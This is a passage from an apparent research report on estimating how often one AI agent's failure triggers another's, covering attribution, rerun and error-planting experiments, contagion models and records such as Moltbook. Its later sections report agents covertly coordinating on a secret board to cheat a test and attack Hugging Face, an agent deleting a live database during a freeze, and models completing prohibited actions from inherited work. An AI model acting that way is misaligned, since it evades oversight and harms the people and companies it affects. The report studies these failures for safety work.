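In these tests the program also had the correct answer to the task. A working fleet usually lacks that answer, and without it full traces gave 59% and 26%. The tests used models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and current models would probably do better. By October 2026, attribution on single-agent runs was nearly saturated, so *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out of its tests. Attribution remains harder on runs with several agents, which are the ones that matter for the cross-agent share.

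Some of the measured accuracy may not come from diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounder. If decisive errors in a benchmark tend to come early, a program that always guesses an early step will score well even though it ignores what happened in the run. The paper therefore reports the gain over a guess based on position alone.

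Even perfect attribution of this kind would not give the triggered share, because it identifies only one decisive error per run. Suppose one run contains a single error that ruins the result, and another contains an error that triggers four more. The triggered share is 0% in the first run and 80% in the second. Calculating the share requires identifying, for every failure, which other failure triggered it or establishing that none did.

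The labelling rules can also hide triggering. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, TraceElephant's rules attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have been saved until then. That is sensible for deciding what to repair. But the verifier's failure depended on the earlier error, so it is a triggered event. An analyst who took the label as the origin would wrongly count it as background.

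### How wrong labels distort the share

Suppose a program decides whether each failure was triggered. It correctly labels a fraction *a* of the triggered failures, and wrongly labels a fraction *b* of the background failures as triggered. If the true share is p, the measured share is

q = ap + b(1 − p)

The table shows the result for three programs:

| True share | Balanced (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | Quick to blame messages (a = 0.9, b = 0.4) | Misses many links (a = 0.5, b = 0.05) |
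|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 45% | 10% |
| 30% | 38% | 55% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 28% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 41% |

The balanced program makes every fleet look more average than it is. Both lopsided patterns are likely in practice. When a false figure passes from one agent to another, a program will tend to attribute the second agent's mistake to the message, even if that agent would have made the same mistake by itself, and this raises *b*. Links that bypass the log, like the empty file in the AI Village, lower *a*.

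A company that knows *a* and *b* can correct the distortion with p = (q − b)/(a − b). If the balanced program reports 38%, this gives the correct 30%. However, the correction magnifies any error in *a* and *b*. If the company estimated *b* from 100 background failures, its 95% interval would run from about 12% to 28%, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 19% to 38%. Published accuracies can't be used for *a* and *b*, because they measure how often a program finds the one decisive error in a failed run. To estimate *a* and *b*, the company has to check a random sample of its own failures by a better method.

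### Rerunning with one step changed

The better method for testing whether one failure triggered another is to restore the run to the moment before the earlier failure, correct that failure and let the agents continue. If the later failure disappears, the earlier one may have caused it. A single rerun is weak evidence, because language models are partly random and the second attempt may have succeeded by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead compares how often the run fails with and without the correction.

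Suppose the coding agent fails in 70 of 100 reruns when the false figure is left in place, and in 20 of 100 when it is corrected. Then at least 50 of the 70 failures, or 71%, depended on the false figure. An analyst could count the original failure as 0.71 of a triggered event, much like the fractional counts used in expectation-maximisation.

*Causal Agent Replay* also divides the credit when a failure has two causes. It uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. If a bad release needed both a coding error and a missed review, each gets half the credit, so the release counts only once. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the method's tests used only two artificial models, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

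A change that prevents a failure doesn't always identify its parent. If the analyst tells the coding agent to check every figure against the database, the failure may disappear even though the research agent made the error. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by rerunning, acknowledges that an effective fix need not be the earliest cause. To find a parent, the analyst should correct the suspected failure and change nothing else.

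The rerun also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference between the original and the restored run came from the restoration. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical byte for byte, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference.

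All five restored copies of each state agreed, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how they would affect a language model. If the analyst starts both versions from the same restored state, the comparison is still fair, though it may describe a slightly different run from the one that failed. Exact repetition may be impossible with provider-hosted models, so the analyst needs many reruns of each version.

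Choosing what to correct is harder. If the research agent also wrote 40,000 into the customer database, correcting only its message leaves the wrong number there. The rerun then measures only the effect of the message to the coding agent. To measure the full effect of the failure, the analyst has to start the rerun from a point before it happened.

One experiment of this kind comes close to measuring a triggered share. The ChainSWE benchmark, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, gives coding agents a series of bugs in one code repository. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the repository was reset to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. The reported share of downstream failures due to inherited code is 48%. The success rates imply a smaller share of 35%, which is the 22.4-point difference divided by the 63.5% failure rate with inherited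 code. The 48% may cover a narrower set of failures, or include some that a second attempt would have avoided by luck. Either share is substantial, but failures caused by an agent's own earlier work count towards the triggered share and not the cross-agent share.

### Planting an error

Researchers who want to rerun natural failures may have to wait a long time for them to occur. In a seeding experiment, they instead put a known error into one agent's output and follow it through the team. They rule out common causes by randomly choosing which runs get the error.

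Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in teams built on six frameworks. An agent counted as having adopted the claim if its output stated it or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. They modelled the probability sᵢ that agent i holds the claim in round t:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, and passes it to a given reader with probability β. The fitted values depended on the shape of the network:

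| Network | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, around one hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links inside layers | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The chance of passing the claim over one link is a poor guide to how far it spreads through a team. The decentralised teams had by far the lowest chance per link, yet nearly every agent ended up with the claim. At a per-link chance of β = 0.37, an agent that reads four others who all hold the claim has an 84% chance of adopting it in a single round, and it faces the same risk again in the next.

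For the same reason, β is not a branching ratio. An agent that holds the claim can pass it on in every round and to several readers, but a reader that has adopted it can't adopt it again until it drops it. The triggered share in such an experiment is also a poor estimate of the share in a working fleet, because it depends on team size. If one planted claim spreads to everyone in a team of five, four of the five adoptions are triggered, or 80%. In a team of ten, nine of the ten would be, or 90%.

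Xie and colleagues also derive a warning sign. A rare claim should start to spread if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where A records who reads whom and ρ(A) is its spectral radius. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the warning never appears. But with β at 0.92, a claim planted in the first agent would have a 72% chance of reaching the fifth with every link passing it on at the first attempt. The spectral radius had the same weakness for ten agents working in a line.

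### Errors that fade along a chain

The very low values of δ suggest that agents hardly ever give up a false claim. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. By the end, the score for unsupported claims fell to 84% of its starting value in the two-agent chains and 64% in the three-agent chains.

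The order of the models explains part of that drop. Each model's average matches the average for one position, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The later models may simply have made fewer unsupported claims. In a separate comparison of all six orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first in the main runs. Working from other agents' answers therefore seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 to 0.09, less than the drop of 0.15 across the main three-agent chains.

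Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims from one answer to the next:

| What the next agent did | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Weakened a false claim | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept a false claim | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made a false claim worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Changed the claim's meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |
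| Distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |

Excluding claims that started as true, false claims survived in some form about 54% of the time at the first handover and 46% at the second. If survival at one handover is independent of survival at the other, about a quarter of the first agent's false claims reached the third agent.

The 0.54 doesn't belong in the branching matrix, though, because the second agent might have made some of those claims without reading the first agent's answer. A fair estimate needs a comparison in which the second agent sees an answer without the false claim. Correction also lowered factual accuracy in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. The last row of the table counts new failures that arose during revision.

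In the layered teams of *From Spark to Fire*, by contrast, an agent passed on the planted claim with probability 0.92 per round. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it already knows, but not a detail specific to the task, such as which software version a project needs. Another is that *From Spark to Fire* tracks a single planted claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues track whatever the models got wrong. Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with planted errors in their design but report no results for them, so the difference can't be explained from their paper.

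### Separating an agent's own risk from passed-on risk

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, estimate both sources of failure before the agents have exchanged a single message. Their system, HalluProp, compares each agent's role description with the task and looks at who will read whom. It then calculates the risk hᵢ that agent i fails:

hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) Π(1 − tᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the agent's own risk, and tᵢⱼ is the chance that a failure passes from agent j to agent i. Suppose an agent's own risk is 10%, and it reads one other agent, which fails 30% of the time and passes on half of its failures. The first agent's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%. It would have failed anyway in 10% of runs, so the remaining 13.5 points, or 57% of its failures, are triggered by the other agent.

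HalluProp is better at finding risky agents than at measuring the share of failures triggered by other agents' failures. Its average AUC was 84.6% on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and medicine, but AUC measures only ranking. A system can rank agents well even if all its probabilities are wrong, and the share depends on the size of those probabilities.

The formula also cannot represent one agent correcting another, since reading another agent's output can only raise the risk. It overstates the risk in loops, too. Suppose each of two agents has a 10% risk of failing on its own and passes half of its failures to the other. Each agent then fails with probability 14.5%, but repeating the calculation until it settles gives 18.2%, because an agent's own failure comes back through its partner and is counted again. This raises the apparent share of triggered failures from 31% to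 45%.

The training data suggest a simpler measurement, because Lin and colleagues labelled agents' failures both before and after communication and could tell which agents changed. Suppose 1,000 answers include 200 wrong ones when the agents work alone. After each agent reads another agent's wrong answer, 90 wrong answers become right and 60 right ones become wrong, leaving 170 wrong. Up to 60 of those 170 failures, or 35%, could have been triggered by the answers the agents read, even though the total fell.

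A control is still necessary because some answers change whenever an agent tries again. If 40 right answers also become wrong on a second attempt without messages, only about 20 of the 60 are due to the messages, and the triggered share is about 12%.

### Estimating one column of the branching matrix

If a seeding experiment separates the direct effects of an agent's failures from the indirect ones, it can estimate that agent's column of the branching matrix, which holds only the direct effects.

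Suppose a company has a research agent, a coding agent that uses the research agent's figures, and a reporting agent that reads the output of both. The research agent later writes a second report from its own notes, which no other agent reads during the run. The company runs 200 tasks normally, then runs them again with a false figure in the first research report. It runs them a third time with the same false figure, but gives the reporting agent the coding agent's output from the matching normal run, so the false figure can't reach the reporting agent through the coding agent.

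| Agent that fails | Normal runs | With the false figure | Indirect route blocked | Total effect per seed | Direct effect per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, second report | 20 | 60 | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coding | 20 | 120 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reporting | 30 | 90 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The column is therefore 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10. One research failure directly triggers 0.8 failures on average, of which 0.6 are in other agents. The total effects add up to 1.0 because they include another 0.2 reporting failures, which are triggered by coding failures and belong in the coding agent's column. An analyst who used the total effects might wrongly conclude that the research agent's failures replace themselves indefinitely.

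With 200 runs of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 0.08 on either side of the estimate. That is precise enough for the link to the coding agent but not for the direct link to the reporting agent, which could be from 0.02 to 0.18. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 3,000 runs of each kind. Weak links take many runs to measure precisely, and a large team may have many of them.

The company also has to convert the column into a share of all failures, because it chose how many errors to plant. It multiplies the column by the research agent's number of natural failures, then divides by the team's total. If the research agent fails 100 times a month and the whole team fails 400 times, research failures directly trigger about 60 failures in other agents, or 15% of the total. To get the full cross-agent share, the company has to repeat the experiment for the coding and reporting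 agents.

The failure rate must include runs in which an agent catches the error. In the example, the coding agent did not fail in 80 of the 200 runs with the false figure. Dropping those runs would raise its failure rate from 60% to 100%. Two existing datasets leave such runs out. Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs described in *ReCast* (2026), keeps only the planted errors that turned a success into a failure. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also discard runs in which later agents recovered. Both choices make sense for training a program to find decisive errors, but neither dataset can be used to measure how often errors spread.

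### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one. Agents that run on the same model share blind spots, so they often miss each other's natural errors. If a different model or a researcher writes the planted error, the receiving agent may notice it more often, which would make the estimate of how often failures spread too low. An error written to be convincing would make the estimate too high.

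Where a planted error appears also affects how often models correct it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. A company that plants every error in messages could therefore seriously underestimate how often agents repeat their own mistakes.

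The mix of planted errors also has to match the mix of natural ones. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's natural failures are formatting slips that trigger an average of 0.1 further failures each, and the rest are wrong figures that trigger 0.8. The average across natural failures is 0.17. If the company plants equal numbers of both kinds, it will measure an average of 0.45.

Removing natural errors avoids most of these problems. The company can take a random sample of recorded failures, restore each run to just before the failure, and compare reruns that contain the original error with reruns that contain a correction. The errors keep their natural wording, source and frequency. This method works only for failures that somebody noticed, so planted errors are still useful for kinds of error that often go unrecorded.

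Neither method can measure triggering that takes longer or involves more agents than the experiment does. The chains in *Hallucination Cascade* had at most three agents in the main runs, and benchmark tasks usually end when the team submits an answer. Experiments like these would miss an error that affects other agents only after six weeks in a shared note, or one that spreads only when hundreds of agents use the same file.

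## Models and records of large agent populations

Researchers have begun to model failures in populations of hundreds of agents or more, and a few records of such populations now exist.

### A common shock and contagion in one fleet

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US central bank, give a fleet of agents two ways to fail together. The first is a shock that reaches every agent at once, such as a faulty update to a shared model. The harm from agent k over some period is

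Hₖ = aₖS + Xₖ

where S is the total size of the shocks, aₖ is the agent's exposure to them, and Xₖ is the harm from its own failures. Adding agents evens out Xₖ but not S, which appears in every agent's total. In one simulation, expected harm per agent was 0.35 in arbitrary units, but the average over the worst outcomes was about 1.3, however large the fleet. Without the shock, the worst outcomes came down towards 0.30 as the fleet grew.

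The second way is contagion, which follows the Hawkes model for several groups described earlier, with each agent as its own group. Each kernel is φₖⱼ(t) = Γₖⱼ g(t), where Γ is the branching matrix and g is a pattern of delays shared by all links. In the simplest version, each failure triggers η others on average, spread evenly over the fleet. The spectral radius is then η, and if η is below 1, the triggered share of failures is also η. Splitting the fleet into m equal, isolated segments divides the spectral radius by m. For example, failures multiply without limit at η = 1.5, but if the fleet is split into two isolated halves, each has a spectral radius of 0.75. Failures then settle at a steady rate, and 75% of them are triggered.

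This result assumes that agents do not replace the contacts they lose. If each agent sends as many messages as before to half as many partners, the spectral radius returns to 1.5, and the split's only effect is to confine each cascade to half the fleet. The simple version also assumes that an agent's failure is no more likely to trigger another failure in that agent than in any other. Nearly all triggering in a large fleet is then between agents, so this version leaves out agents that mostly repeat their own mistakes.

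Nagaraj and Lee prove separate results for shocks and contagion. The result on shocks assumes that the agents' own failures are independent, so it leaves out contagion, and the result on contagion assumes a steady background, so it leaves out shocks. An analyst has to combine the two to calculate the share of failures that were triggered by other failures. Suppose a fleet of 100 agents has 200 background failures in a month, an outage stops all 100 agents once, and each failure, including triggered ones, triggers 0.5 others on average. The 300 background and outage failures then lead to 300 triggered failures, so the triggered share is 50%.

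Nagaraj and Lee call calibrating their illustrative parameters "the central open problem". The rate of fleet-wide shocks is hard to estimate because a company may have seen only one, or none. If it has seen one in three years, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 120 years to nearly two a year. The branching matrix is hard to estimate even from simulated data. At a spectral radius of 0.95, the simulated failure rate varied so much that Nagaraj and Lee excluded it when reporting how well the simulations matched the theory.

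They also warn that problems can spread through two channels at once. A compromised agent may pass on a problem through a shared tool, or persuade other agents to act on it. A cautious version of the model adds the two channels' branching ratios. Two channels with a ratio of 0.6 each would then total 1.2, so a company that recorded only tool use could believe its fleet was stable when it was not.

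### An epidemic model and its reproduction number

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat harmful behaviour as an infection that passes between agents' working sessions. A session can turn harmful spontaneously or after receiving another session's harmful work. It can then pass that work on until it corrects itself or somebody stops it. If all sessions are alike, the reproduction number is

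R₀ = (contact rate ÷ recovery rate) × adoption probability

Suppose a harmful session hands its work to three others an hour, recovers after half an hour on average, and each recipient adopts the harmful plan with probability 0.4. Then R₀ = 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and each spontaneous case produces a cascade averaging 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 sessions, including the original. With several types of session, R₀ is the spectral radius of a branching matrix that counts harmful sessions instead of failures.

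When each harmful session produces exactly one failure and R₀ is below 1, R₀ equals the branching ratio and the triggered share. This equality does not hold when sessions fail repeatedly. Suppose R₀ is 0.5 and every harmful session fails four times, with each later failure triggered by the one before. One hundred spontaneous cases then lead to 200 harmful sessions in total and 800 failures. Of these failures, 700 (87.5%) are triggered, but only 100 (12.5%) are triggered directly by another session, so R₀ matches neither share.

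They also differ in a large outbreak, because R₀ describes the start, when almost every session is still unaffected. In a standard epidemic with R₀ = 2 and 1,000 well-mixed sessions that cannot be infected twice, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 797 sessions. If one case started it, the other 796 are triggered. Each infected session therefore infects just under one other on average, although the first would infect two on average.

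Wu and colleagues measured part of the adoption probability, but not the contact rate, the recovery rate or R₀. They gave models 20 administrative and technical tasks in three versions: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and a half-finished piece of work in which another model was already about to do it. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action:

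| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

If these rates applied to every handoff, R₀ would pass 1 at about 2.5 handoffs per harmful session for the least susceptible model and at just over one for the most susceptible. But the rates are poor estimates for a working fleet, because each inherited history ended with the harmful action fully prepared and the recipient only had to continue. When the researchers cut the histories short, DeepSeek neither did harm nor completed the task safely in any of 60 attempts. Ordinary messages between agents rarely contain a prepared action, so they may spread harm much less often.

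The 0% figures are also uncertain, because each comes from only 20 runs. Wu and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 14%. A true rate of 0.1% would also usually produce no cases in 20 runs, but would give a 63% chance of at least one spontaneous case in 1,000 tasks.

### Two kinds of error in an agent's work

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models the errors of a single agent that a person can supervise. A *state error* is a false belief or report about the project, and an *action error* is an invalid action. An error of either kind can raise the later rate of both kinds, as in a Hawkes process with two groups. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong address after 5.3 minutes, and at 8.4 minutes it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. This order is consistent with the first error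 triggering the second, but the agent might have made the second error anyway.

They fitted a version of this model to AgentLogs, a collection of coding agents' work on GitHub. The data had 163 sessions from five software projects, with 50 action errors and 111 state errors. They estimated the parameters from 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. Adding the history of earlier errors to the model raised the log-likelihood of the error times by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), equivalent to making each observed error about 21% more probable.

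The result is fragile. Only eight of the test sessions had more than one error. An earlier test on 26 sessions gave a gain of 1.9, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5, so it could not rule out that history did not help. Yan and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and note that changes in activity or task difficulty could also produce the clustering. In the fitted model, some effects of earlier errors can also offset others, so the model is nonlinear and does not give a unique share of triggered errors.

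A second fit used 950 runs of ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent's goal conflicts with its constraints. These runs have no time stamps for individual steps, so the researchers measured time by the number of decisions. History improved the predictions here too. Both datasets follow single agents, so neither contains information about whether one agent's failures trigger another's.

The rest of the paper uses invented parameters to work out when a person should take over. When triggering was three times as strong, the best policy the researchers found raised the time under human control from 1% to 74%, and the average number of errors per run fell from 5.6 to 5.1. A low failure count can therefore mean that people are watching closely, even if failures would spread easily without them.

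### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agent failures and vulnerabilities from 2022 to September 2026. An AI agent acted in 380 of its 487 records. Three problems with the registry prevent a useful fit of a triggering model.

Its dates mostly reflect when reports were published. More than half the records (285) are vulnerabilities reported to a vendor or demonstrations by researchers, and only five of those involved actual harm. A researcher who finds a flaw in spring may publish it in August with ten others. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 75 have the same website as their first source. A Hawkes model fitted to these dates would show strong clustering, much of it due to when researchers publish.

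Each record describes the system, how the incident began, its consequences and the safeguards involved, but not which earlier incident led to it. The rules for merging reports also leave out much of the triggering an analyst would want to count, because a campaign gets a single record however many systems it affects. An incident in which hundreds of agents follow one another therefore counts once.

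Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged 602 candidate reports into the registry's 487 records. Nobody knows how many incidents were never disclosed or how many agents were running, and Kumar and colleagues say the registry should not be used to estimate failure rates. Missing parent incidents would bias the triggered share for the same reason as in earthquake catalogues, and here the analyst cannot even estimate how many are missing.

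The registry is more useful for choosing which errors to plant in an experiment. It has 92 records of failures with no attacker, including one in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The InjecAgent test suite has no failures of this kind because an attacker starts each of its 1,054 cases.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its archive records comments rather than failures, but it gives the time of each comment and the post or comment it answers, so an analyst can count replies without estimating who answered whom.

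In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied 223,317 comments from the first week. Discussions with at least one comment averaged 6.43 comments, of which 5.57 replied to the original post and 0.86 replied to another comment. About 13% of comments were therefore replies to other comments, so each comment received 0.13 direct replies on average. The triggered share and the branching ratio are equal here because both divide the same number of replies by the same number of comments. If the 119,677 posts also count as events, every comment has a parent and the triggered share rises to 65%.

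A simple Hawkes model would fail on these counts because its single branching ratio assumes that comments and replies receive the same number of replies on average. Comments on a post received an average of 0.153 replies, but replies to those comments received only 0.008. Eziz also reports a value of 0.154, based on how quickly discussions become rarer as depth increases, but warns that it is not an identified branching ratio.

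About 9.6% of comments received a direct reply during the week. When a reply came, the median delay was 4.55 seconds, and 90% of first replies arrived within 50 seconds. An exponential kernel fitted to these delays had a half-life of 41 seconds. The fitted model predicted roughly the right number of replies, but its median delay was 40 seconds, far longer than the observed median.

Such quick replies are surprising because the software behind most of these agents typically activates them at intervals of four hours or more. A finding in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) may explain them. Over two weeks that include the week Eziz studied, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another. If these accounts also wrote many of the fast replies, the measured delays mostly reflect the behavior of a few scripts.

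Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from human influence. Agents post at regular intervals when they follow their schedule, but a person can prompt them at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Li takes a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest were unclear.

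A shutdown of about 44 hours provided a partial check of the classification. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners. A separate measure based on what the agents wrote was not significantly related to their timing, so it does not support the classification.

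The cut-off at 1 is a serious problem for measuring triggering. Events that occur independently at a steady rate have a coefficient of exactly 1, and events that trigger one another have a higher one. An agent that posts in bursts because other agents provoke it would therefore look human-influenced. An outage can cause the same error. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among eleven intervals, has a coefficient of about 1.5. Li's results are better evidence that many agents had human help than that any particular burst involved it.

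The distinction still matters when measuring the share of failures triggered by other agents' failures, because a human prompt is an outside cause, and many owners may prompt their agents about the same news story.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than eight months of activity on Moltbook, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, with a fitted exponent of 1.23. Activity therefore has a long tail that Eziz's reply times do not show. The two results are compatible because Eziz's reply times describe only the first reply to a comment, while the comment rate describes all comments on a post.

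The shape of discussions on Moltbook also shows that an apparent sign of criticality can mislead. The depth and width of a discussion had the inverse relation expected from a branching process at the critical point. However, both would grow with the square root of the number of comments in a critical process, while on Moltbook depth hardly grew and width grew almost in proportion to the number of comments. These results exclude discussions with 100 or more comments, which make up only 0.5% of posts but contain about 62% of all comments and include the largest cascades.

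### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the agent that had created the board ran low on its computing budget, it handed its work to a successor, which assigned jobs to other agents.

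Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of a wider effort to cheat on the test. An analyst would therefore have to decide whether an agent's failure began when it started cheating or when it joined the attack.

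Some of the links between agents are clear. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites the investigation's figures for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 of which acted on a direct assignment from another agent. In a separate random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%, 95% interval about 17% to 48%) had received an assignment that led back to a single coordinating agent.

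The cross-agent share could be higher or lower than 25%. It could be higher because an agent could follow others without an assignment, by reading the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. It could be lower because an agent with an assignment might have joined without it. Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 97 were seeking information about how the test was scored, and that shared aim could have led many of them to the same target.

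In Graber's model, each agent decides for itself whether joining is worthwhile, based on what everyone on the board can see. When somebody posts a useful discovery, many agents change their decision at once. This looks like contagion, even though the joining agents do not influence one another.

This counts against the idea that each new attacker recruited the next, but it doesn't show that the joiners' failures were background events. A few agents made the discoveries, some of them through prohibited actions. If a later agent would not have joined without a discovery made that way, the earlier agent's failure triggered the later one's. The triggered share could therefore be very high even if most of the 700 never influenced any other agent.

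Agents that never found the board are a poor comparison group for those that did. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had ever solved. Agents on the board might therefore have broken more rules than the others even if they had never read a message.

The published timeline gives the hour when each agent first read the board and when its attack started and ended, but not who assigned its work. Graber points out that adding the time of each agent's first assignment from a coordinator would let researchers test whether assignments made agents attack earlier or more often. They could compare agents that arrived at the same hour with similar budgets. The result would still describe only one outbreak in an unusual test, and would not show how often such outbreaks begin.

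### The closest published figures

No published study appears to give a triggered share for AI agent failures. The existing records each lack something that an estimate needs:

| Record | Are the events failures? | Times | Links between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Some are | Mostly publication | None |
| AgentLogs | Yes | To the second | One agent per session |
| ODCV-Bench | Yes | Order of decisions | One agent per run |
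| Moltbook | No | To the second | Parent of each comment |
| July 2026 incident | Yes | Partly by the hour | Partial |

ODCV-Bench comes closest to measuring the failures that an agent triggers in itself. Yan and colleagues counted 270 decisions with a technical failure, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, in 159 of the 950 runs. If the runs did not affect one another, no earlier recorded failure could have triggered the first one in each of these 159 runs, so at most 111 of the 270 failures (41%) were triggered by an earlier recorded failure.

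The fitted model suggests a lower figure. For an agent that makes one tool call per decision, the estimated effects of one failure on all later decisions add up to about 0.17 further failures. Yan and colleagues say that their coefficients do not represent branching ratios, and 0.17 should not be used as one because it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the fitting method deliberately pulls the effects of history towards zero. It could be too high because the model allows for differences between AI models and between tasks, but not for a particular AI model being unusually bad at a particular task. The data are compatible with any triggered share from zero to 41%.

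The July 2026 incident is the closest record of failures that agents trigger in one another. Investigators had access to the agents' transcripts and messages, so they could trace many more links than the published timeline contains. Tracing those links could show which agents followed which, but not how many would have joined anyway.

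## Designing a measurement for a population of agents

A company that runs its own fleet of agents could measure the triggered share, because it controls both what it logs and what its agents receive. It would be sensible to estimate the share from ordinary records first, since that takes little work, and then test the estimate with an experiment.

### Fix the definition and the time scale

The company should write down what counts as a failure before anyone looks at the data, since the choice can change the share greatly, as it did in the invented log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from where an error entered to where it showed, and found a median of five recorded hops between the two. If every step in a five-hop chain counts as a failure, five of the six failures are triggered (83%). If only the original error and the final symptom count, the share is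 50%, and if only the symptom counts, it is zero.

In 26 of the 95 runs, a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure. The company therefore needs a rule for failures with two causes, such as counting the failure once and dividing it between the causes.

The measurement plan also has to specify the longest delay over which one failure can trigger another. If agents reread their notes for weeks, the plan could set two limits, such as one day and six weeks, and require a figure for each. It should also include the severity cut-off and the rule for merging duplicate records.

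### Log enough to tell the explanations apart

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that wraps around an existing team of agents and records most of what an analyst needs. For each message, it stores the sender, the receiver, the channel, an identifier and a fingerprint of the text, which lets the analyst recognise the same text elsewhere. For each call to a language model, it stores the provider and the model's name.

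The company should also record when each failure happened, what each agent read (including shared files), and the shared conditions described earlier, such as the model version and the provider's status.

### Fit models with and without triggering

The next step is to fit several models to the same log:

| Model | Background rate | Triggering |
|---|---|---|
| A | Follows measured conditions | No |
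| B | Follows measured conditions, plus hidden disturbances | No |
| C | Follows measured conditions | Yes |
| D | Follows measured conditions, plus hidden disturbances | Yes |

A comparison between triggering and outside causes is fair only if both explanations are equally flexible. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* gives the outside explanation of a burst as many parameters and as fine a time resolution as the triggering explanation. *A sparsity test for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2024) tests for triggering while allowing the background rate to drift.

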